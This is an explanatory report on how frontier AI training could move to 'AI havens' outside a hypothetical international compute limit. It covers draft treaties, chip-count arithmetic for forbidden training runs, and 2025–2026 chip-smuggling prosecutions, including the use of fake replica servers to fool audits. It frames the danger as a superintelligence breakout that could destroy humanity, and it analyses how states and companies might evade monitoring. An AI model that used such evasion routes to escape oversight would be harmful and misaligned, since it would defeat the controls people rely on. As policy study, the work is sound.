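# AI havens: how frontier AI training could move to countries outside an international limit on computing power

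## How an international limit on AI training would work, and how it could leak

An AI haven is a country that stays outside an international limit on AI training and hosts the training that the limit's members forbid or restrict. There are no AI havens today because there is no international limit. Researchers have drafted several limits, mostly because they fear that a company will build an AI system far more capable than people before anyone knows how to keep it under control. All the drafts face the objection that a developer could train somewhere else.

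Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, the developer runs huge amounts of data through it and corrects the weights a little after each batch. The computing power this takes is called compute. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) puts the training of GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI released in 2019, at about 2 x 10^21 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at ten thousand times as many. Running a finished system, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it.

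### Why the drafts regulate chips

Ideally, a treaty against dangerous AI would limit how dangerous a system may be, but nobody knows how to write that rule because a system's abilities can't be predicted with confidence before it is trained. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting compute, which can be measured, although they would prefer to limit capabilities. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate how much a run will use before they start, and whoever operates or monitors the data centre may be able to check the figure.

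Large training runs also need a lot of specialised hardware. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of the day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) to train, but only a few to run. This difference is the reason to act at the training stage, and it also makes a leak hard to contain. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A haven would therefore need its large cluster only during training, and the model could then run almost anywhere.

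The chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of them. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and that probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory, with no rival of comparable scale, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have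 one to three.

A treaty organisation could therefore follow new chips from factory to data centre by watching a fairly small number of sites. This works less well for China, which has the beginnings of its own supply chain, and it doesn't cover chips already sold and shipped, which Barnett considers much harder to track than new production.

### Training thresholds

A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. Domestic law already uses thresholds in a mild form. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties (*Beyond Training*, 2026). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties for runs above 10^26 FLOP until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level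 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them.

A treaty would ban training runs for which these laws require only paperwork. Each published draft forbids runs above a limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and most also require monitoring or a licence for runs well below that limit.

FLOP are a crude measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that systems for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms quickly make any fixed threshold obsolete, and that a model's training compute is a poor guide to how people will use it. The report concludes that thresholds work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. A treaty would rely on them more heavily, by using them to decide which training to ban. A filter that catches a harmless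 model only creates some paperwork for the developer, but a ban set at the wrong level either stops harmless work or allows dangerous work. The treaty's drafters address this by setting the threshold low and letting a technical body change it later.

As of December 2026, no treaty limiting training compute is in force and governments aren't close to one, so this section describes a hypothetical treaty. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's term for AI since that autumn.) Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a way for the two countries to notify each other about dangerous incidents, but did not expect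 comprehensive AI governance. In November, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement is missing.

### Four ways out

A treaty binds only the states that join it and whatever those states can control. Leakage happens when an activity moves to where a rule doesn't apply or can't be enforced, instead of stopping. A developer that wants to carry out a forbidden training run can move chips, the company or its staff to a country outside the treaty, or rent chips there. Each option puts a different part of the work beyond the members' control.

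In the most literal kind of leak, somebody ships chips to a non-party, a state that the treaty does not legally bind, and builds a data centre there. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, but smugglers could try to evade the ban, and it can't recover chips that were in the country before the treaty began. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips. Barnett thinks that members could manage a small number of uncooperative states through diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force. If such states held enough untracked hardware, tracking as a whole could fail.

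A developer in a member state can train without moving any hardware by renting chips in a non-party's data centre and using them over a network, which is known as remote access. Only data and money cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to stop. The ban may still legally cover the developer, since the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each member to stop every entity within its jurisdiction from training above the limit. However, inspectors have no right to enter the data centre where the training takes place. The draft allows rental in the opposite direction, where a customer from a non-party uses chips inside a member state that inspectors already watch, though its commentary mentions cutting off such customers if necessary.

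A developer could move its legal home to a country outside the agreement, so that it no longer counts as an entity within a member's jurisdiction. Members would then need another way to control it, such as through its owners, its suppliers or the citizenship of its staff. But its existing data centres would remain in member territory and under inspection, so the move would achieve little unless the company could also buy or rent chips abroad.

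Treaty drafts restrict research as well as training, because a way to get the same capability from a third of the compute would in effect make the limit three times as loose. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose checking on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Barnett observes that the scheme breaks down if researchers move to states that won't cooperate. The small number of researchers also helps member states, because a government that tried to recruit many of the top people for a secret project would have trouble hiding it.

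A serious attempt would combine several of these, but chips are the one ingredient with no substitute. A country with plenty of chips can hope to attract the rest, but no country can do a large training run without them, even if it has a famous company and a hundred excellent researchers. The amount of hardware a haven would need can be calculated.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The size of a run equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip does per second, times the number of seconds. Take Nvidia's H100, the chip that the drafts and much of the literature use as a yardstick (an "H100-equivalent" is an amount of hardware that matches one H100). Its peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a common number format for training. Chips never sustain the peak in real training, partly because they spend time waiting for data, so assume 4 x 10^14 useful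 FLOP a second, about 40% of it. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. One H100 then delivers

4 x 10^14 x 8.64 x 10^6 ≈ 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP

and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 of them. Each step up by a factor of ten in the size of the run multiplies the chips by ten. The table adds what a patient developer could do in a year, along with rough figures for power and price. Power follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who reckon 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The price follows Scher and colleagues, who put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and it leaves out buildings, networking and electricity.

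| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | H100s needed for a year | Power for the 100-day run | Price of the chips for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 80 | 0.3 MW | $9 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 790 | 3 MW | $90 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 7,900 | 29 MW | $900 million |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 79,000 | 290 MW | $9 billion |

The 40% is an assumption, and Scher and colleagues use a different one. In their example, the chip runs at half its peak rate and uses 8-bit numbers, which it handles about twice as fast. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Under the table's assumption, the same cluster would need about five years. The chip counts could therefore be off by a factor of two or three, but the choice of threshold changes them by a factor of a thousand.

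If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, almost any country could host a forbidden training run. A university or medium-sized company could afford the $9 million of chips needed, and a site that small is very hard to spot from the air. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take 290,000 chips and 290 megawatts of continuous power, and few countries outside the agreement could arrange that without its members noticing. A higher limit therefore leaks less, but only in the narrow sense that fewer places could host a run that breaks it.

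But a haven could break the limit without doing anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download. A haven that trained another model of that size with the same methods would violate the treaty without giving the world anything it didn't already have. The limit is set low to provide a buffer. If dangerous systems turn out to need 10^26 FLOP, a haven needs 29,000 chips to build one, wherever the treaty sets its limit. The limit does determine how close members may come to that point and how much warning they get when a haven starts to grow. In that case, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would let members train dangerous systems legally.

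These figures shrink over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a rate of three times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days, in the year a treaty begins. At three times a year, the same 100-day run takes about 3,200 chips after two years and 360 after four. At 60 times a year, it takes about 480 chips after one year. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

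Members can respond by lowering the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to do this. Lowering it keeps the limit effective within member countries, but inspectors must then cover ever smaller sites. It doesn't remove any chips from a haven, where the same 3,000 GPUs can train more capable models each year even if no one adds to them.

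*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that limits on compute also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A haven with just enough chips for one forbidden run would have none to spare for experiments. It could still use whatever researchers elsewhere publish, which is why the drafters also want to restrict research in member countries. Barnett adds that tracking human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems become able to do AI research themselves.

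Two further developments make powerful models less dependent on a single large cluster. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, each of which might be too small for inspectors to look at. They also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. This is inference, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* reviewed the existing threshold rules and found none that imposes any duty on inference. A haven could in principle take a model that members trained legally and run it on a scale they would not allow, though this would also take a lot of chips.

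### How much leakage a limit can tolerate

Every rule is evaded to some extent, and people mostly tolerate it. Whether they could tolerate some evasion of a limit on AI training depends on the kind of harm the limit is meant to prevent.

When a company avoids tax through a haven, the government loses about as much as the company would have paid, and the total harm is the sum of these losses. Suppose companies owe a government $100 billion and avoid $10 billion of it through havens. If a new rule recovers half of the avoided tax, the government is $5 billion better off. The rule was probably worth having even though it missed the other half, and the government can tighten it the next year.

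The drafters of AI treaties worry about a different harm, one that a single violator can cause for everybody. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. People can reasonably call that record a success, but an AI treaty with four such exceptions would have failed completely, given the drafters' view of the danger.

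Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from AI depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever fraction of the total they make up, unlike tax, where a government can learn most of what it needs to know from the share that escapes. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20 million. A treaty that brought 99% of them under inspection would still leave 200,000 outside. If each matched an H100 and one developer controlled them all, they could perform about 7 x 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

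Partial enforcement can still reduce the risk substantially. If ten havens each had a 2% chance of producing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Closing five of them would cut it to just under 10%. Unlike with tax havens, however, the remaining 10% is a chance of losing everything, with no opportunity to tighten the rule afterwards. Partial enforcement can also buy time. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. In both cases, developers outside the limit would catch up by continuing their work where they already are.

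As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips working together, a few dozen that go missing here and there won't make it possible. A treaty can therefore withstand a lot of leakage if the chips stay scattered, but very little if one actor can gather them. The tolerable amount depends on how the most compute any single outsider can put to one purpose compares with the amount a dangerous training run requires. Nobody knows the required amount, and better algorithms reduce it every year.

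People who doubt that a single AI system could do such damage could accept a limit with some leaks without believing that AI is harmless. Scher and colleagues also list unemployment, surveillance and propaganda as risks, and much of that harm adds up in the way lost tax revenue does. A treaty with gaps would still prevent a fair part of it. The case for a nearly watertight limit therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for taking the risk of catastrophe seriously.

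## What draft treaties would do about countries that do not join

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, has the most complete plan for dealing with countries that do not join. It would start as a pact between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. At first, almost every country would be outside the treaty, including the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply machines and memory that the chip industry depends on. The treaty's rules for outsiders therefore have to keep havens from forming and give those countries a reason to join.

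Members would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. They would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, meaning further training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the treaty. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors can check how its owner uses it.

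The post-training limit exists because people can already download models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Members can't recall those models, but they can stop anyone from improving them much. This limit looks easier to break in secret than the main one. By the drafters' figures, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so an undeclared cluster of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

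The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and inspect data centres, and in an emergency its head could change the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and nearly the same rules for countries that do not join. The main difference is that a 15-seat council would make most decisions by majority vote.

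### What members promise about outsiders

Under Article I of MIRI's draft, each member would assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures to stop non-parties from developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this doesn't oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. A small member could probably continue most of its ordinary trade with a haven and leave it to the United States and China to apply pressure, as long as it didn't obstruct them.

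Under the same article, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Non-parties have not agreed to this rule, so in practice it states what members will try to bring about. Article II adds that members will presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because its disputed status makes ordinary membership awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that failed, the treaty would not cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

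### How the articles would apply to a developer that leaves

Suppose a company in a member state has a data centre with 30,000 H100s and wants to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a little under 100 days. Article IV forbids the run, so the company decides to move to a country that has not joined the treaty.

Article V requires 14 days' notice of any chip transfer, and the technical body has to approve it. If a company wants to move its chips to a non-party, Article VI requires the body to refuse by default. The company also can't write the chips off as broken and export them as scrap, because Article V treats a faulty chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

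The company would have little more success buying new chips after it moves. Sellers in member states face the same presumption, and inspectors follow each new chip from the factory until somebody installs it in a declared facility. The non-party would also have trouble building its own factory, since members would normally refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. Even between members, every transfer of this equipment needs the consent of both the United States and China. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can make new ones for much longer, and the drafters worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

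Article VI covers far more than AI chips. Members would need authorisation to sell a non-party any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. The technical body could grant authorisation freely, but withholding it would put far more pressure on a government than the loss of AI chips alone. It would also give a non-party a much stronger reason to smuggle chips or make its own.

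The company could try renting chips. If they are in a member state, Article IV requires the host government to stop the run. If they were already in the non-party, inspectors can't reach them, and the old home state's duty to stop the company may end once the company has moved its legal seat.

In a post defending the draft against the objection about non-parties, MIRI replies that a haven's stock of chips will shrink because chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. The point about breakdown is sound, but obsolescence is a weaker argument because the treaty would itself restrict research into better chips and stop members from training larger models. As long as they still work, 30,000 H100s could do the same forbidden training run in the treaty's third year as in its first.

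The company also needs people and money. Article VIII bars members from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips for it. The drafters had in mind projects split across countries, such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Any of these countries that is a member must stop the part that happens on its territory.

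MIRI's post says these duties "travel with people and organizations" and make it unlawful for people from member countries to help with banned research anywhere. The article's wording is narrower and obliges states to prevent prohibited research by entities within their jurisdiction. The laws each member passes would determine whether that covers an American engineer working in a haven. A footnote suggests that members might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, but the articles don't require this.

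The draft treaty would not stop engineers from leaving. Article IX provides for interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work, and the version in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds monitoring of their whereabouts. MIRI's post also proposes discouraging AI researchers from travelling to uncooperative states, threatening them with arrest if they do banned research there, and paying former AI developers to work on something safer. Paying them would force a haven to outbid the members. This might not cost much, because few people are essential to frontier training. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who led an AI lab at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

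If the company still finds enough chips and staff to start building, members might detect the project through the intelligence they share under Article X, though the article only encourages them to look for dangerous projects in non-parties. Members also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could encourage someone inside the haven to report the project. MIRI's post lists another available tool, challenge inspections, which are searches of a suspected site on 24 hours' notice. These require access from the host government, which a non-party has not promised to give.

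Article XII, the draft's last resort, lets a member take what the draft calls protective actions if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of its rules. Except in emergencies, members first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member taking it must publicly name its target and the conditions under which it will stop. Members may not use it to annex territory or change a regime, and other members promise not to retaliate. The treaty would not settle whether international law allows any of this against a state that never signed.

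The low threshold weakens the article. Because members presume that any unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, a haven that merely matched a model already free to download could meet the definition. Proportionality ought to rule out an airstrike in that case, but the member that wants to act makes the first judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Since both council members must agree, either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The book's version has a better safeguard, because a majority of the 15 seats could rule against a great power.

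The company's prospects would therefore depend mostly on how many chips the non-party already had, because new ones would be very hard to get if the export controls worked. If the country had already bought 30,000, members' only remaining options would be persuasion, sanctions and force.

### Reasons to join, and the price of leaving

A government that joins may keep and buy AI chips under supervision, without other states trying to stop it. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive, although it mostly lifts a penalty that the treaty itself creates. MIRI's post also suggests that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and that richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help pay for monitoring. It proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so that companies there can't undercut competitors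 who follow the rules. The draft itself has no such ban, although Article XII would allow trade restrictions against a country that was actually working towards superintelligence.

Leaving is much harder than never joining. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and spend that year surrendering its clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions afterwards. These strict terms make sense because the drafters expect members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, and a member that left with its data centres intact would become the best-equipped haven.

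However, these terms could put off the countries the treaty needs most. A state that already has many chips keeps them if it never joins, but loses them all if it joins and later withdraws. A cautious government might therefore wait to see how the treaty works before joining. Members could respond by penalizing countries that stay out, and MIRI's post recommends trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans for chip-rich countries that inducements fail to persuade.

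A departing state might also refuse to hand anything over. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, but they left these out of the text and relied on minimal deterrence.

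### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a narrower arrangement, in which frontier training continues under supervision. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that regulated frontier AI at home, following standards from a new International AI Agency, could import large numbers of state-of-the-art AI chips. A country that failed its assessment could improve its rules and ask for another.

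The agreement would grow out of the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, chiefly to keep advanced chips from China. Governments would begin with a registry that gives every advanced AI chip an identity number and records each change of owner. Belfield thinks that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Governments would then add random audits of suppliers, and later security features on the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would wait until the last phase to cut off countries that stayed outside the agency.

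Belfield argues that the countries that make chips would have no reason to supply what he calls a "compute haven". They would already have their own rules for frontier AI, and a haven would undercut those rules, take business from their companies and perhaps produce an unsafe system that harmed them. Only a few countries would have to refuse, since the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

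This is a good argument about governments, but companies and brokers sell the chips. A seller keeps the profit from a shipment to a haven while everyone shares the danger, so the refusal works only as well as each government's export controls. Belfield's comparison with tax havens also slightly weakens his case, because those havens undercut other countries' rules too, and the other countries tolerated them for a long time.

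His plan has the advantage of restricting much less. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a country outside the agreement could keep buying phones, cars and laptops as before. A haven's old chips would also lose their value faster than under MIRI's draft, because members would continue to build better ones and train larger models. The haven would fall behind the frontier, though it could still train systems the members considered unsafe.

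The larger difference is that Belfield's agency might not include China. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, because the United States and China are rivals, China objects to the export controls, and the West fears espionage. He argues that his agreement would be better for China than the current controls, since it would at least offer a way to regain access to chips. But until China joined, the agreement would not cover the world's second most advanced AI country or the chip industry it is building.

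### Objections and replies

MIRI largely accepts the objection that a treaty would slow careful countries while reckless ones race ahead, and it writes in its post that partial adoption could raise the odds of extinction or war. It replies that a coalition in control of the chip supply can keep everyone else from racing. Such a coalition would need both the United States and China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China would be the country best placed to continue outside the treaty because it has domestic chips. If both joined, no remaining country would have a frontier developer at the same level or an easy way to equip one.

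Even then, MIRI admits that if members discovered a project in a haven and doubted they could stop it, some might abandon the treaty and use their own chips to join the race. Putting those chips in declared facilities makes such a breakout easier to see and interrupt. Scher and colleagues concede that it could still happen quickly, whereas a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the factories were destroyed. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could continue to use existing AI systems, and because destroying it would make political support for the treaty harder to win.

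Monitoring countries that do not join also costs money, and the cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it. Small countries with little intelligence capacity would have the most reason not to join. MIRI expects the United States and China to pay most of the early cost, and under its draft only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget. One rich founder could in principle pay, so this answer to the cost problem depends less strictly on having both countries. The book's version is less generous to small states, since every member contributes on a scale based on the United Nations' own.

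Companies may resist the treaty more effectively than governments do. Companies in prospective member states will point out that foreign rivals avoid the costs of compliance. Companies in other countries will lobby their governments to stay out, because they could make huge profits by pushing closer to superintelligence and would bear almost none of the damage if it went wrong. MIRI worries that this reluctance could spread from one country to the next. Its remedy is the ban on imported AI services, which is stronger the larger the market an outsider would lose. If the United States and China both closed their markets, a company in a haven would have trouble earning back the cost of a frontier model, but if only one did, the company could sell to the other. A government that wanted superintelligence for military power might not care about sales at all.

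The last difficulty is that restrictions encourage people to get around them by smuggling chips, making their own or finding algorithms that need fewer. Belfield agrees but argues that American export controls have already created the same incentives. In 2024 he judged that a self-sufficient rival supply chain was years if not decades away. MIRI calls it virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies are all members. The claim fails if China stays out, because China is trying harder than any other country to make that hardware. MIRI also thinks that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage with better algorithms, though it would need much less time if the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

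The two proposals differ widely on the scale of chip smuggling. Belfield wrote that most assessments found the diversion of chips to be small and insignificant. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If one developer could gather the chips in one place, even 100,000 would be more than three times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

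## Chips bought through brokers: the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on whether smugglers could supply a haven comes from American efforts to keep AI chips out of China. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips there. Sellers could send the same chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence until November 2026, when the United States tightened its rules for Southeast Asia.

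Prosecutors describe similar schemes in many of these cases. A manufacturer sells servers, the computers that hold AI chips, to a company that claims it will use them in a country where the sale needs no licence. The sale looks lawful, but the company is either a front for customers in China or a broker that resells to them. The servers go to the declared country or one nearby, where somebody repacks them and ships them on. By then the manufacturer has been paid and can no longer see where the servers go. Except where somebody has pleaded guilty, the accounts below are allegations.

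### The prosecutions

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors in New York filed an indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

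In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang got a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, Super Micro shipped the servers, often from the United States, to its site in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

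Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports usually give this figure as the size of the case. The only amount that prosecutors specifically say went to China is at least $510 million worth of servers, shipped between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount is probably larger, because the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's study *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China, which suggests more than $1.25 billion.

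The defendants allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors, including during an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. They reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, after moving labels and serial numbers onto them. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, and has left the board. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

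The Earthmade case followed a simpler route. Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In one order described in the indictment, Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips and shipped them from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

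Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* dates that order to January 2024. It also reports that Earthmade, the intermediary, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October of that year. The $300 million figure is the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China. Lui first appeared in court on the day of his arrest, and prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail.

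The Tampa case is much smaller, but prosecutors reported how many chips were involved. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the owners of Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never handled a property deal, worked with two other men to buy Nvidia chips through the company and send them to China via Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 carried 400 A100s, the generation before the H100. Investigators stopped two more, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s, a later version of the H100. The four men allegedly received $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors charged them in November 2025.

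In a fourth case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge because it had real data centres that could use the chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion and cites press reports that the company was the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. No prosecutor has announced charges against Megaspeed, and it denies wrongdoing.

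The suspicion comes partly from a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported, in passages that Epoch AI quotes, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, but some might have been in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI considers it possible that any number from zero to 50,000 went to China.

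Megaspeed said in December 2025 that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. On 10 November 2026 the Malaysian trade minister said his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and had no evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry announced an investigation and said it had never cleared Speedmatrix, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

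Malaysian police had been investigating possible chip diversion through the country since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, but the home minister would not say whether they had found any diversion. Singapore is investigating whether servers that Megaspeed declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

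The Korea Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over an affair, reportedly with the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. Nvidia's board had said earlier that it had no reason to suspect harm to company secrets or national security.

Later that month, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, traced the serial numbers to an unnamed Malaysian customer. The customer had legally received the rack as a sample in late 2025 and had signed a promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents link it to a site associated with Alice Huang. This doesn't establish that Megaspeed was the customer.

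Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a separate case. Prosecutors allege that the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that it would use their servers itself, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Two other companies bought 917 of Aperia's servers, worth more than $100 million, in 41 transactions. A director linked to both is due in court again on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

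### From money to chips

Prosecutors mostly give sums of money, but the Earthmade order provides a price per chip for estimating how many chips those sums bought. Lui's 27 servers cost $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. A server of this type normally holds eight H100s, so the order contained 216 chips at about $35,000 each, with the rest of the server included in that price. Megaspeed's imports cost nearly the same, at $4.6 billion for 136,000 chips, or about $34,000 each.

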